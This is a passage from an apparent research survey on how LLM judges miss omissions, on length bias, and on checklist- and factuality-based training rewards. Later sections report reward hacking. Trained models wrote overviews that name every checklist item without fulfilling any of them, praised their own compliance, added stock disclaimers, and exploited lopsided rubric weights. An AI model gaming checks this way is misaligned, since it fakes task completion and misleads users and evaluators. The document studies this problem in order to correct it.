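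All-or-nothing scores are also hard to compare when checklists differ in length. GPT-5 scored 73.9% on conversations that tested instructions from earlier turns, where checklists averaged 6.1 items, and 72.8% on those that tested instructions in the system prompt, where checklists averaged 9.8. If items fail independently, GPT-5 met about 95% of the individual items in the first group and 97% in the second. The instructions from earlier turns were therefore probably harder to follow, despite the slightly higher score.

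### Do checklists include what the user didn't say?

Most checklists closely follow the prompt's wording. Qin et al. acknowledge that their checklist mainly covers explicit intentions. In *XIFBench* (2025), GPT-4o extracts the requirements from each instruction, and human annotators check a sample to confirm that the instruction explicitly states each one. He et al. avoided prompts with ambiguous intentions.

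One InFoBench instruction asks for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews, and one of its three grading questions is whether the questionnaire is helpful for that purpose. Of the three, this question is closest to what the user wants, but Qin and colleagues single it out as hard for graders to agree on. They designed the harder half of their benchmark partly to avoid such cases.

Checklists help graders agree partly by leaving out some of what the user wanted. If a user asks how many piano tuners work in Chicago, the checklist might require only an estimate, and "about 100" would pass. An expert could add an item that requires the response to explain its assumptions, but would first have to decide that the user needs them.

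The same limit applies when a model writes the checklist. He et al. trained a version of Llama 4 Maverick to write checklists and compared its items with those that experts had written for the same prompts. Training raised the F1 score from 0.64 to 0.79, so the lists still differed noticeably. If a generated checklist omits a requirement, even a perfect judge will not detect that a response ignores it.

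### Nuggets: facts a good answer should contain

Graders can also take requirements from documents about the subject. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has used this method since 2003. Assessors first list "nuggets". *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) quotes a passage in which Ellen Voorhees defines a nugget as a fact that can be judged either present in a response or absent from it. The assessors then label the nuggets that a good answer must include "vital" and the rest "okay".

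TREC now applies the method to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from the results. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 round. One question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. Assessors identified vital nuggets in the relevant documents, such as the fact that rulers sold slaves to European traders, and okay nuggets, such as the fact that the rulers' actions had a lasting negative impact on Africa.

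For each answer, an assessor or a language model labels every nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported. The main score is strict:

vital score = vital nuggets fully supported / all vital nuggets

A partly supported nugget counts as zero.

In 2025 the organizers switched to longer requests. They also divided each request into its parts, so that they could measure how many parts an answer covers. A part counts as covered if the answer fully supports at least one nugget that belongs to it, vital or not. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, illustrate this with a request about the social impact of sports:

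| Nugget | Part of the request | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes' pay is very unequal (vital) | Pay | Fully |
| Events like the Olympics foster national pride (vital) | Culture | Partly |
| Business interests shape pay and media rights (vital) | Business | Partly |
| Sports build community identity (okay) | Social impact | Fully |
| Leagues profit most from broadcasting and sponsorship (okay) | Business | No |

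If these were all the nuggets, the vital score would be 1/3. The answer would cover two of the four parts, pay and social impact, but it would cover social impact through a nugget labeled "okay" rather than "vital".

Real systems show a similar gap. Assessors graded 20 systems by hand on 22 requests. The best one said something substantive about 70% of the parts of the requests, but fully stated only 39% of the vital nuggets, the facts that the assessors considered essential. It left out or only partly stated the rest.

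This is some of the best recent evidence on omissions, because people both checked the nuggets and graded the answers. But it doesn't show how much the language model contributed to the omissions. An answer may lack a fact because the system's search never found the right document, and the limit of 400 words per answer may also have forced some omissions.

Nuggets can capture needs that the user didn't express, which is useful because people new to a subject often can't list what a good answer should include. The request about sports, for example, mentions cultural influence but not national pride. But grading on unstated needs can also be too demanding, since many users wouldn't mind if an answer left out national pride. Language models seem more inclined than people to call a nugget vital. On the same questions from 2024, automatic grading marked 66% to 70% of its nuggets as vital, while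 the human assessors marked about 60% of theirs.

### Completeness in medical answers

In medicine, the unstated part of a request can matter most. HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, grades answers to health questions against a separate list of criteria for each conversation. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following.

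The completeness criteria cover essential information such as "key steps, risks, or next actions". For example, if someone asks how much of a painkiller to take, a criterion could require the answer to list the symptoms that call for a doctor, even if the person didn't ask about them.

HealthBench's completeness score may not count every omission. If a user asks two questions and gets one answer, the omission could count under instruction following, which includes whether the response addresses a specific part of the input. Context awareness includes asking for missing details when necessary. A study of omissions should therefore look at the individual criteria as well as the category scores.

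### Comparing the methods

| Method | Who writes the requirements | Implied needs | Human work | Agreement with reference labels or human graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding filter | The judge, for each response | Included in the judge's instructions | None per prompt | Each judge missed 63% to 81% of (probably) ineligible responses |
| InFoBench | Experts | Few | Writing and checking each list | 89% of yes/no answers |
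| AdvancedIF | Experts | Few | Writing and reviewing each list | F1 of 0.72 |
| TREC nuggets | Assessors, often from a model's draft | Yes, if the documents contain them | 1 to 2.5 hours per question | Strong for ranking systems, weaker for single questions |

The figures in the last column measure different things, so they don't show which method is best. The FACTS judges decided whether a whole response was good enough, which is harder than deciding whether it contains ten reviews.

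The methods also require work at different stages. The FACTS filter needs no preparation, but it takes three judgments for each of 1,719 prompts, or about 5,200 for every model tested. A checklist or a set of nuggets takes a lot of work to write but can be reused for any number of models. TREC assessors needed about two and a half hours to write the nuggets for one question from scratch, and about an hour to edit a model's draft.

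Pradeep and colleagues tested how much of this work a language model can do. They ranked the systems once by human scores and once by automatic scores, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. When GPT-4o did all of it, τ was 0.89 against grading by assessors who had edited a model's draft nuggets, so the two methods agreed on the order of about 94% of pairs. τ was 0.73 against grading with nuggets that the assessors had written from scratch.

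Agreement was much weaker for individual questions. With the edited nuggets as the reference, τ averaged 0.49, which means roughly three in four pairs were in the same order. It rose to 0.66 when GPT-4o graded the answers against the assessors' edited nuggets instead of its own. If the budget covers people for only one of the two jobs, these results favour having them write the requirements and having a model check the answers. Even then, Pradeep and colleagues' results give little reason to trust the automatic verdict on any one answer.

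Automatic scores are less reliable than the rankings they produce. In 2024, GPT-4o was stricter than the human assessors, marking 27% of the edited nuggets as fully supported compared with their 36%. In 2025, GPT-4.1 was more lenient than people. Across the 20 systems for which Upadhyay and colleagues report both human and GPT-4.1 grading, the average vital score on the same nuggets was about 25% when people checked the answers and 34% when GPT-4.1 did. The system that people scored highest rose from 39% to 48% under GPT-4.1 but fell behind the system they had ranked second.

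Small errors by the judge matter most under all-or-nothing scoring. He and colleagues report an F1 of 0.72 for o3-mini, but that doesn't measure how often it rejects a requirement that the response has met. If it did so 2% of the time, a flawless model would pass about 86% of checklists with 7.4 items, the average length for AdvancedIF's single-turn prompts. That is close to the 86.9% that GPT-5 scored on those prompts. If the score were instead the average share of requirements met, the same judge would lower the flawless model's score by two points.

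## When do graders overlook what is missing?

An LLM judge may overlook an omission when it grades a response alone but penalize it heavily when it compares the response with a fuller one. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that small bans such as "no commas" strip content from answers. They had GPT-4o mini grade answers from Llama-3.1-8B both independently and in pairs. The bans lowered the average score by 3.5% under independent grading and by 23.4% under pairwise grading. The ban on lists did not lower the score under independent grading but lowered it by 12.9% under pairwise grading.

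According to the researchers, graders overlook what is missing when they read a short answer alone. Its sentences are usually accurate and well formed, so a grader finds nothing to object to and has no fuller answer to compare it with. For example, a one-paragraph account of how vaccines work reads well to someone who hasn't seen a seven-step version.

The two grading prompts also differed in other ways. The independent prompt combined scores for informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness. Because a short answer can still be clear, the combined score understates the loss, but probably not by much. If the combined score is a plain average, and clarity and helpfulness had not changed at all, informativeness and depth would still have fallen by only about 7%. The pairwise figure is for comprehensiveness alone, and that prompt included the instruction to "be discriminating, use the full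 scale", which could widen the gap by itself.

### Does pairwise grading exaggerate the loss?

These are the average scores out of 10 for Llama-3.1-8B, with the lower left figure worked out from the 3.5% drop:

| Answers | Graded alone | Graded side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Without a ban | 8.54 | 9.22 |
| With a ban | 8.24 | 7.07 |

Side-by-side grading widened the gap between unconstrained and constrained answers from 0.30 to 2.15 points. More than a third of the increase came from higher scores for the unconstrained answers, even though being next to a shorter answer can't make an answer more thorough. The change of prompt may explain some of this, but contrast with the shorter answers probably explains some too. With the same judge and prompt, Mistral-7B's unconstrained answers averaged 8.15 next to its longest constrained answers and 8.90 next to its shortest.

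A preference for longer answers may also have affected the scores. When lists were banned, Mistral-7B's answers lost many of their original claims but became slightly longer, and GPT-4o mini rated them 4.9% more comprehensive than the originals. GPT-4o had rated them slightly lower.

Human evaluators reported a 27.0% loss of comprehensiveness for Llama-3.1-8B, but they also read the answers side by side. They rated the shorter answers 14.7% worse for conciseness too, which is odd unless a poor overall impression of those answers lowered all their ratings. If that impression accounts for about 15 points of the 27, a loss of about 12% remains, more than three times what independent grading found. So independent grading misses most of the loss, even though pairwise grading probably exaggerates it.

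### Finding deleted lines

Models can fail to notice what is missing from a copy even when they have the full original. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models by giving them an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asking them to list the missing lines. The 4,302 tasks used poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed changes to computer code. The score is F1, which falls when a model misses a deleted line or lists one that is still there.

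| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 |

A short program could get all of these tasks right. Three of the models also did a reversed version, finding lines from Harry Potter that the researchers had inserted. They scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code. These scores somewhat overstate the models' ability, since a sentence about Harry Potter stands out in a poem or a program, while a deletion may leave text that reads smoothly.

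Models did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that heavy deletion often removes several lines in a row, which a model can recite without interruption, while scattered deletions keep interrupting it. Part of the effect may come from the metric. If a model finds 80% of a poem's missing lines and wrongly lists three others, its F1 is 0.86 when 50 lines are missing but 0.67 when five are, because the three wrong lines make up a larger share of its list. Either way, the result is discouraging for grading, where the typical problem is one missing fact in an otherwise good answer.

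The proposed cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on the relevant parts of its input as it processes each token. Deleted text leaves nothing to attend to. To test this, the researchers put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. The result fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the markers also show where the deletions are and how many lines are missing, which would help any reader, whatever its architecture.

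All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. But the task is easier than grading because the model is given the original, and the remaining lines match it word for word. A judge that grades an answer about wind energy has only the request to compare it with, so it has to infer what a full answer would contain before it can detect an omission.

### The same weakness in 2026 judges

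Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested newer judges on a task closer to real grading. Doctors increasingly use AI "scribes" to turn recorded consultations into clinical notes. The researchers checked a set of notes against the transcripts, then made flawed copies, removing one fact from each of 293 copies and adding or altering one in each of 202 others. The judge read the transcript with a single note and scored the note. The researchers calculated how often the flawed copy scored lower than the intact note, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

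| Judge | Added or altered fact | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, checks accuracy only, yes or no | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| GPT-5.4, best of eight designs | 0.939 | 0.634 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores accuracy and completeness | 0.961 | 0.683 |

Telling the judge to look for omissions mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not anything was missing. When GPT-5.4 gave a yes-or-no verdict on accuracy alone, it flagged 9.6% of notes with an omission and 8.9% of intact ones. When the prompt also asked about completeness, it flagged 40.3% and 31.8%. If one note in five had an omission, only about 24% of those flags would be right, compared with 20% if notes were picked at random.

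GPT-5.4 ran without reasoning in these tests, to match what many companies can afford. High reasoning effort raised one design's score for detecting missing facts from 0.570 to 0.670, but the judge was still far better at detecting added or altered facts. The team also runs a commercial judge, whose standard prompt includes an instruction not to treat omissions as errors. With that prompt, the judge scored 0.518 on missing facts. Deleting the instruction didn't help (0.505), and explicitly instructing the judge to report important omissions raised the score only to 0.556.

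The same weakness appears outside medicine. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers that contained planted mistakes. They caught 71% to 86% of the wrong entries but only 10% to 15% of the deleted ones. These rates come from the hardest condition, in which one model worked without extra information. The ratio between them changed in easier conditions, but reviewers still did worse on deletions, even when the researchers accounted for false alarms.

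### When judges prefer length

Many judges seem to reward length, which is easier to detect than completeness. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared pairs of summaries of the same article. The longer summary won about 74% of the pairs with a clear winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. This doesn't prove a bias toward length, because the longer summaries may have been more complete.

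*Judging the Judges* (2026) distinguishes a preference for completeness from a preference for length. When judges chose between a response and a padded version of it, three favoured the padded version, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44, while Claude slightly preferred the original (−0.12). When they chose between a complete response and a truncated one, all four picked the complete response at least 88% of the time. These judges could recognize completeness when the complete response was also longer, but three of them also favoured length alone.

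A judge that favours length can penalize a concise answer and overlook omissions in a long one. It could make both mistakes with the three replies about the meeting minutes, by preferring the four paragraphs that omit the tasks to the complete 25-word reply.

To measure this bias, *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) splits a test set by whether the better answer is the longer or the shorter one:

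length bias = accuracy when the longer answer is better − accuracy when the shorter answer is better

A judge that is right 85% of the time when the longer answer is better and 60% of the time when the shorter answer is better has a bias of +25 points. Its overall accuracy depends on the mix of pairs. If the longer answer is better in 90% of them, the judge's overall accuracy is 82.5%, and the bias barely shows in that figure.

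Reward models can have the same fault. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier research in which reward models learned to score longer responses higher even when the extra text didn't help.

### What a length correction removes

AlpacaEval, which ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a comparison model, gained a correction for length in 2024. The correction fits a regression to the judge's choices and then removes the part due to length. In simplified form:

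P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + φd))

Here d is how much longer the model's answer is than the comparison answer, φ is the effect of length, and c is everything else. Setting d to 0 gives the estimated win rate at equal length. For example, suppose φ is 0.8 and a model's answers are one unit longer than the comparison answers. If the model wins 69% of the time, c + φd is 0.8, so c is 0 and the corrected win rate is 50%.

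According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, the correction made the rankings harder to manipulate with wordy answers and brought them closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between models' answers.

But longer answers often win because they contain more of what the user needs, and a regression that includes only length can't separate this effect from the judge's bias toward length. Suppose only 0.3 of the 0.8 is bias, and the other 0.5 reflects content that longer answers usually add. The table below shows the results for four models under this assumption. The last column gives the win rate if the judge responded only to content.

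| Answers | Raw win rate | After correction | Content only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and fuller | 69% | 50% | 62% |
| Long but padded | 57% | 38% | 50% |
| Short but complete | 43% | 62% | 50% |
| Short and incomplete | 31% | 50% | 38% |

Padded answers have higher raw win rates than equally informative concise ones. The length correction reverses this, but it also raises the win rate of incomplete answers from 31% to 50%, level with the fuller ones. It therefore removes the penalty for missing content along with the reward for length. How much this matters in practice depends on how strongly length and content correlate in the data.

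AdapAlpaca, a variant of the benchmark, instead compares each answer with one of matching length, so a model cannot win through length alone. However, if the 13-word reply about the meeting were compared with another 13-word reply, both would probably leave something out, and the winner could still be incomplete.

### Do people notice omissions?

People miss many omissions too, even in subjects they know well. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 experiment in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the physicians failed to correct two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Even so, 90% of them agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

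Fox and colleagues note that these physicians caught omissions about as often as plain errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. This suggests that people may not share the judges' particular weakness with missing content, but the experiment had only four flawed drafts, and the physicians were editing messages rather than grading notes against a transcript.

Detection rates vary with the task. In other studies that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of omissions, and radiologists found an average of 61.8% of missing words in reports. A missing word is easier to notice than a missing fact because it often leaves a sentence that makes no sense.

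All these readers were trained in the subject. Non-experts would presumably do worse, since someone who has never heard of carbon monoxide poisoning can't notice that an answer about a generator omits the warning. This is a reason to be careful with ratings from ordinary users, who often ask a question because they don't know what the answer should contain.

Graders can also notice a gap and disagree about whether it matters. When two AI models rated the importance of the same clinical details without guidance, their agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.18). With a written rubric, kappa rose to 0.66, although the researchers had also changed one of the models and the set of details. In a companion audit of three scribe products, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), one AI reviewer confirmed 9.3% of suspected errors under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient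 ones. An omission rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what standard the grader applied.

### Checks that make omissions easier to find

The most useful change is to give the judge a list of required facts and have it decide separately whether each is present. On one set of clinical notes, Fox and colleagues raised a judge's result for missing facts from 0.570 to 0.634 by adding a list to the prompt while still asking for a single score. When the judge gave a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list, the result was 0.786, so the list alone accounted for about a third of the improvement.

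Averaging the verdicts afterwards loses much of this information. With about 38 facts per note, one missing fact hardly changes the average, which was 95.3% for intact notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. Fox and colleagues instead flagged a note whenever any critical fact was absent. This caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission, compared with 7.6% when they flagged notes whose average fell below a cut-off, at the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

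Even the improved methods miss most omissions. On the full test set, the rule about critical facts caught 24.6% of the flawed notes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the intact ones. A single prompt that told a reasoning model to list the facts and then check them caught 36.9% of the flawed notes and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the intact ones. If one note in five had an omission, about 60% of that prompt's flags would be right. Flagged notes would therefore be worth checking, but the lack of a flag would be only weak evidence that a note was complete.

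A reference answer can serve as the list only if it is complete, because a judge that relies on an incomplete reference will overlook the same gaps in the answers it grades. Fox and colleagues used AI models to check 98 reference notes, written by clinicians for two public datasets, against the transcripts. The models found at least one material discrepancy in every note, and in the larger dataset more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. No human confirmed these findings, so the true number may be lower.

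Graders need more options than "present" and "absent". *Beyond Omission* (2026) compares models' answers in Bengali and English against lists of required information and separates omitted content from content that is incorrect or insufficient. Its main count of omissions showed no difference between the languages, even though two of the three models covered clearly less of the required information in Bengali.

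Finally, anyone who relies on a judge can test it on answers with known deletions. The deleted information must not remain elsewhere in the answer, which is hard to ensure. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. The test should also include intact answers, because a judge that flags every answer will catch every deletion.

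Keeping the length constant shows whether the judge responds to the missing content or just to a shorter text. The complete reply about the meeting ends with "Tom updates the website by 1 May." A test version could end with "Tom updates the company website as agreed." Both sentences have seven words, but the second leaves out the deadline, which the user asked for. A judge that scores the two replies equally has overlooked the omission.

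## Which training methods make answers complete without padding them?

Developers can make a model's ordinary answers fuller by improving the examples it imitates or changing what they reward. A model can't learn to avoid omissions from a judge that overlooks them, and it may learn to pad if the judge favours length. CALIF and IntentCheck mainly stop a model from sacrificing its answer to satisfy a constraint, and answering in two passes helps only when someone sets it up.

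### Longer examples and better ones

A model learns where to stop from the responses it imitates, so the obvious remedy is to train it on fuller ones. *CoachLM* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) started from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples that a GPT-3.5 model generated. Language experts spent 129 person-days checking 6,000 of them and revised about 2,300. In 43.7% of the revised responses, the main change was to cover more angles, add explanations or background, or spell out the reasoning. In only 6.7%, the main change was to correct facts or calculations.

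The researchers trained a model on these revisions and had it revise nearly all of the set, which increased the average response from 44 words to 143. They then trained a small assistant on the revised set and compared it with one trained on the original. Three reviewers, who didn't know which assistant had written which answer, gave the assistant trained on the revised set an average score of 64.3 out of 100 and the other 58.6.

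The reviewers' scoring guide gave credit for "richness" as well as completeness, so the gain doesn't show how much of the extra text was needed. One reviewer thought the revised responses had too much detail for simple requests such as adding two numbers. Another described a case where the revising model treated an invented claim in a response as true and expanded on it.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, trained Llama-2-7B on only the 1,000 longest responses in Alpaca. In 425 comparisons, people told to disregard length still preferred its answers 71.0% of the time over those of a model trained on all 52,000 examples.

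Several tests suggest that length alone did not produce this result. When Zhao and colleagues blocked the stop token for the first 150 tokens, models trained on the full set or on highly rated examples wrote answers about as long as the new model's, but two LLM judges still preferred the new model. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 rewrite the 1,000 training responses to improve their structure and detail. Training on the rewritten responses raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 3.16% to 6.00% and made its answers slightly shorter.

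Neither study counted omissions, and both used models that are now very old. Later work still finds long responses useful for training, but gives a better idea of why. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (2026) compares examples by the length of the response relative to the prompt. For the same total number of tokens, examples with a high ratio helped models predict unseen responses sooner and better. The paper attributes this to the requests, whose answers have to expand most even when they are concise. On that account, the useful examples pair requests that need a lot of content with responses that supply it. But a model that predicts unseen responses well may still leave out part of what a request asks for.

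*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) found no consistent relation between the length of a trained model's own responses and their accuracy. On one reasoning dataset, standard training produced the longest responses and much lower accuracy than the other methods tested, because the model copied the long monologues in its training examples.

### How a checklist becomes a reward

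Examples show a model what complete answers look like, but they don't tell it which part of its own answer is missing. A checklist can do that if the reward depends on each item. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, built such a reward for 130,000 instructions from real conversations:

1. Four small models answer the instruction, some better than others. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads the answers and lists the ways an answer could fail, as yes/no questions with weights from 0 to 100.
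2. The model in training writes two responses to each instruction.
3. The larger model scores each response on each item from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the researchers average the scores. If a program can check an item exactly, they average in its verdict too.
4. The weighted average of the item scores decides which response is better. The researchers keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on any one item and train on them with DPO.

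One real user asked how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects incident command in the fire service. The table shows the five items on the generated checklist and their weights, with invented scores for three possible replies.

| Reply | Explains the effect (100) | Logical order (90) | Several effects (80) | Nothing irrelevant (75) | Concise (75) | Weighted score | Without the last two items |
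|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One effect in one sentence | 50 | 90 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 49 |
| Four effects in two paragraphs | 95 | 90 | 90 | 95 | 80 | 90 | 92 |
| The same four effects plus a page of fire-service history | 95 | 80 | 90 | 20 | 20 | 64 | 89 |

With all five checklist items, the two-paragraph reply clearly outscores both the incomplete reply and the padded one. Without the items on relevance and conciseness, the padded reply scores almost as well as the two-paragraph reply. A checklist reward therefore discourages padding only if it gives enough weight to what the answer should leave out.

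This training raised the share of InFoBench requirements that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met from 78.1% to 84.1%, and its score on FollowBench's content constraints from 60.0 to 66.4. When the same 72B judge gave overall scores without a checklist, the InFoBench result fell to 76.1%, so the improvement came from the checklist rather than the judge. Training with a conventional reward model did nearly as well on InFoBench (83.5%) but lowered scores on FollowBench and IFEval.

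The evidence is mixed on whether checklist training raises scores by padding answers. On AlpacaEval, the gain from this training fell from 2.7 points to 0.9 after a correction for length. On Arena-Hard, a similar test, the gain grew from 3.3 points to 5.6 after a correction for style. Since a length correction also removes some credit for useful content, these figures don't suggest that padding produced most of the improvement.

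Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used the checklist reward directly in GRPO, for questions about medicine and science. A language model writes the items from a reference answer and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. If wⱼ is the weight of item j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response satisfies it and 0 if not, then the reward is:

r = (sum of wⱼcⱼ) / (sum of wⱼ)

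With only one checklist item, this is ordinary RLVR. In the loan example, a second item for the explanation would stop an answer that gives only the name from earning full reward. Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole checklist and give a single rating from 1 to 10, which did better overall than the weighted sum.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others:

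| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no checklist | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Checklist written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Checklist written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Checklist written by people | 34.8% |

The checklists worked better when their writer knew what a good answer contained. In a separate test, dropping the pitfall items, which describe mistakes to avoid, left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are bad at predicting which mistakes matter. If so, automatically written items may do little to prevent padding.

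### Partial credit or none

He and colleagues used AdvancedIF's all-or-nothing rule as a training reward. They first trained a version of Llama 4 Maverick to judge the items, and its agreement with human experts rose from an F1 of 0.52 to 0.73. They then trained another copy of Maverick to follow instructions. Its score rose from 51.4% to 58.1% on AdvancedIF and from 37.4% to 40.3% on MultiChallenge, a separate test of long conversations.

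When the reward was instead the share of items met, the AdvancedIF score was 53.6%. He and colleagues conclude that the stricter reward is better because it encourages the model to meet every item, but their results are thin evidence for choosing between the two. The test gives no partial credit, which favours a reward with the same rule. The results also vary widely between categories. The partial-credit reward did best on instructions from earlier turns (64.4%, compared with 56.4%) but much worse on complex single prompts (49.8%, compared with 66.4%). The published average for a mixture of the two rewards is 55.7%, but its three category scores average 52.8%.

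### Models that learned to satisfy the list

A model can raise its checklist score without writing a better answer. In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, models sometimes wrote a high-level overview instead of an actual response. An overview can mention every checklist item without fulfilling any of them, much like the wind-energy reply that acknowledges "some challenges". The researchers then added an item with the maximum weight to every checklist. It requires the response to address the request directly, avoid excessive or off-topic information, and use a suitable tone.

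He and colleagues found that their model had learned to praise itself, with lines such as "all instructions are followed". They added two items to every checklist, one requiring a clean response without long self-evaluation and the other requiring a complete last sentence.

In one example, a teacher asked for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. The model trained with the extra items wrote five jokes and stopped. The model trained without them also wrote five jokes, but added a note after most of them about which requirements the joke met. It then assured the teacher that it had followed the instructions, revised one joke, and reprinted the whole set several times. Both models supplied the jokes, so a measure of coverage alone would hardly distinguish them. He et al. say the extra items fully solved the problem, but they support this with examples rather than a count.

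Better judges don't remove the problem if the checklist is lopsided. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a model before and after medical training, with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklist, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) traces this result to the rubric's weights. Items that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the total weight. The trained model satisfied 42.5% of these, up from 27.6%, but did worse on items about what an answer should avoid. If those percentages reflect the weights, the improvement was worth about 13.4 points out of 100, more than the 9.8 points for all the other items combined, so the model could have failed every one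 of those and still increased its reward.

After training, the model's answers were longer and contained more claims, but were less concise and less accurate. A bias towards length therefore can't easily explain why the judges preferred the original model when they had no checklist. The survey also cites checklist items, such as advising the user to consult a healthcare provider, that a model can satisfy by adding a stock disclaimer to any answer.

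Shortening padded answers may not be enough to fix them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that cutting a checklist-trained model's answers by 42% left their appropriateness unchanged. A stronger KL penalty restored appropriateness only when the model had stopped learning, which is similar to Yoon's result with constraint rewards. Supervised training on the same checklist data improved on the untrained model, which suggests that the fault comes from optimizing the reward rather than from the data. The paper's method, ProRubric, raised appropriateness by 10.8 points without losing coverage.

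Other researchers change how the reward uses the checklist items. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some aspects of quality steadily decline as the total checklist score rises. Their method compares a model's responses on each aspect separately, so a large gain in coverage can't simply outweigh a loss in conciseness. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty checklists before training. It also describes another method, Rubric Dropout, which hides a random part of the list at each step so that the model never optimizes the same list twice.

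### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

A checklist can include an item that is satisfied by a false statement if the judge doesn't know better. Factuality rewards start from the opposite concern. They check a response's claims against evidence, and therefore risk favouring short answers, as strict fact-checking does. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to avoid this with three terms:

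R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that the evidence supports. B is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 if it doesn't. The constants λ and μ set the weights of detail and relevance.

Suppose someone asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy. The vague reply makes nine general claims about wind power, all true, and hardly mentions disadvantages. The full reply covers both sides in 30 claims, of which 27 are true, and the judge prefers it to the original model's answer. With λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1 and natural logarithms, the rewards are:

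| Part of the reward | Vague reply | Full reply |
|---|---|---|
| Precision term, F / (T + 1) | 0.900 | 0.871 |
| Detail term | 0.023 | 0.033 |
| Relevance term | 0 | 0.100 |
| Total | 0.923 | 1.004 |

The vague reply scores higher on precision alone but lower under the combined reward. The relevance term causes this reversal, because the detail term adds only 0.01 to the gap. With λ = 0.1, the detail term alone would be enough to reverse the ranking, but it would favour a reply with 27 true claims whether or not they were relevant.

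Chen and colleagues tested these choices on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answers over the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
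| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone did not make the answers less detailed. Total claims fell from about 46 to 40, but supported claims increased. This seems to contradict the paper's introduction, which says that a model rewarded only for factuality learns to write much shorter, less detailed answers.

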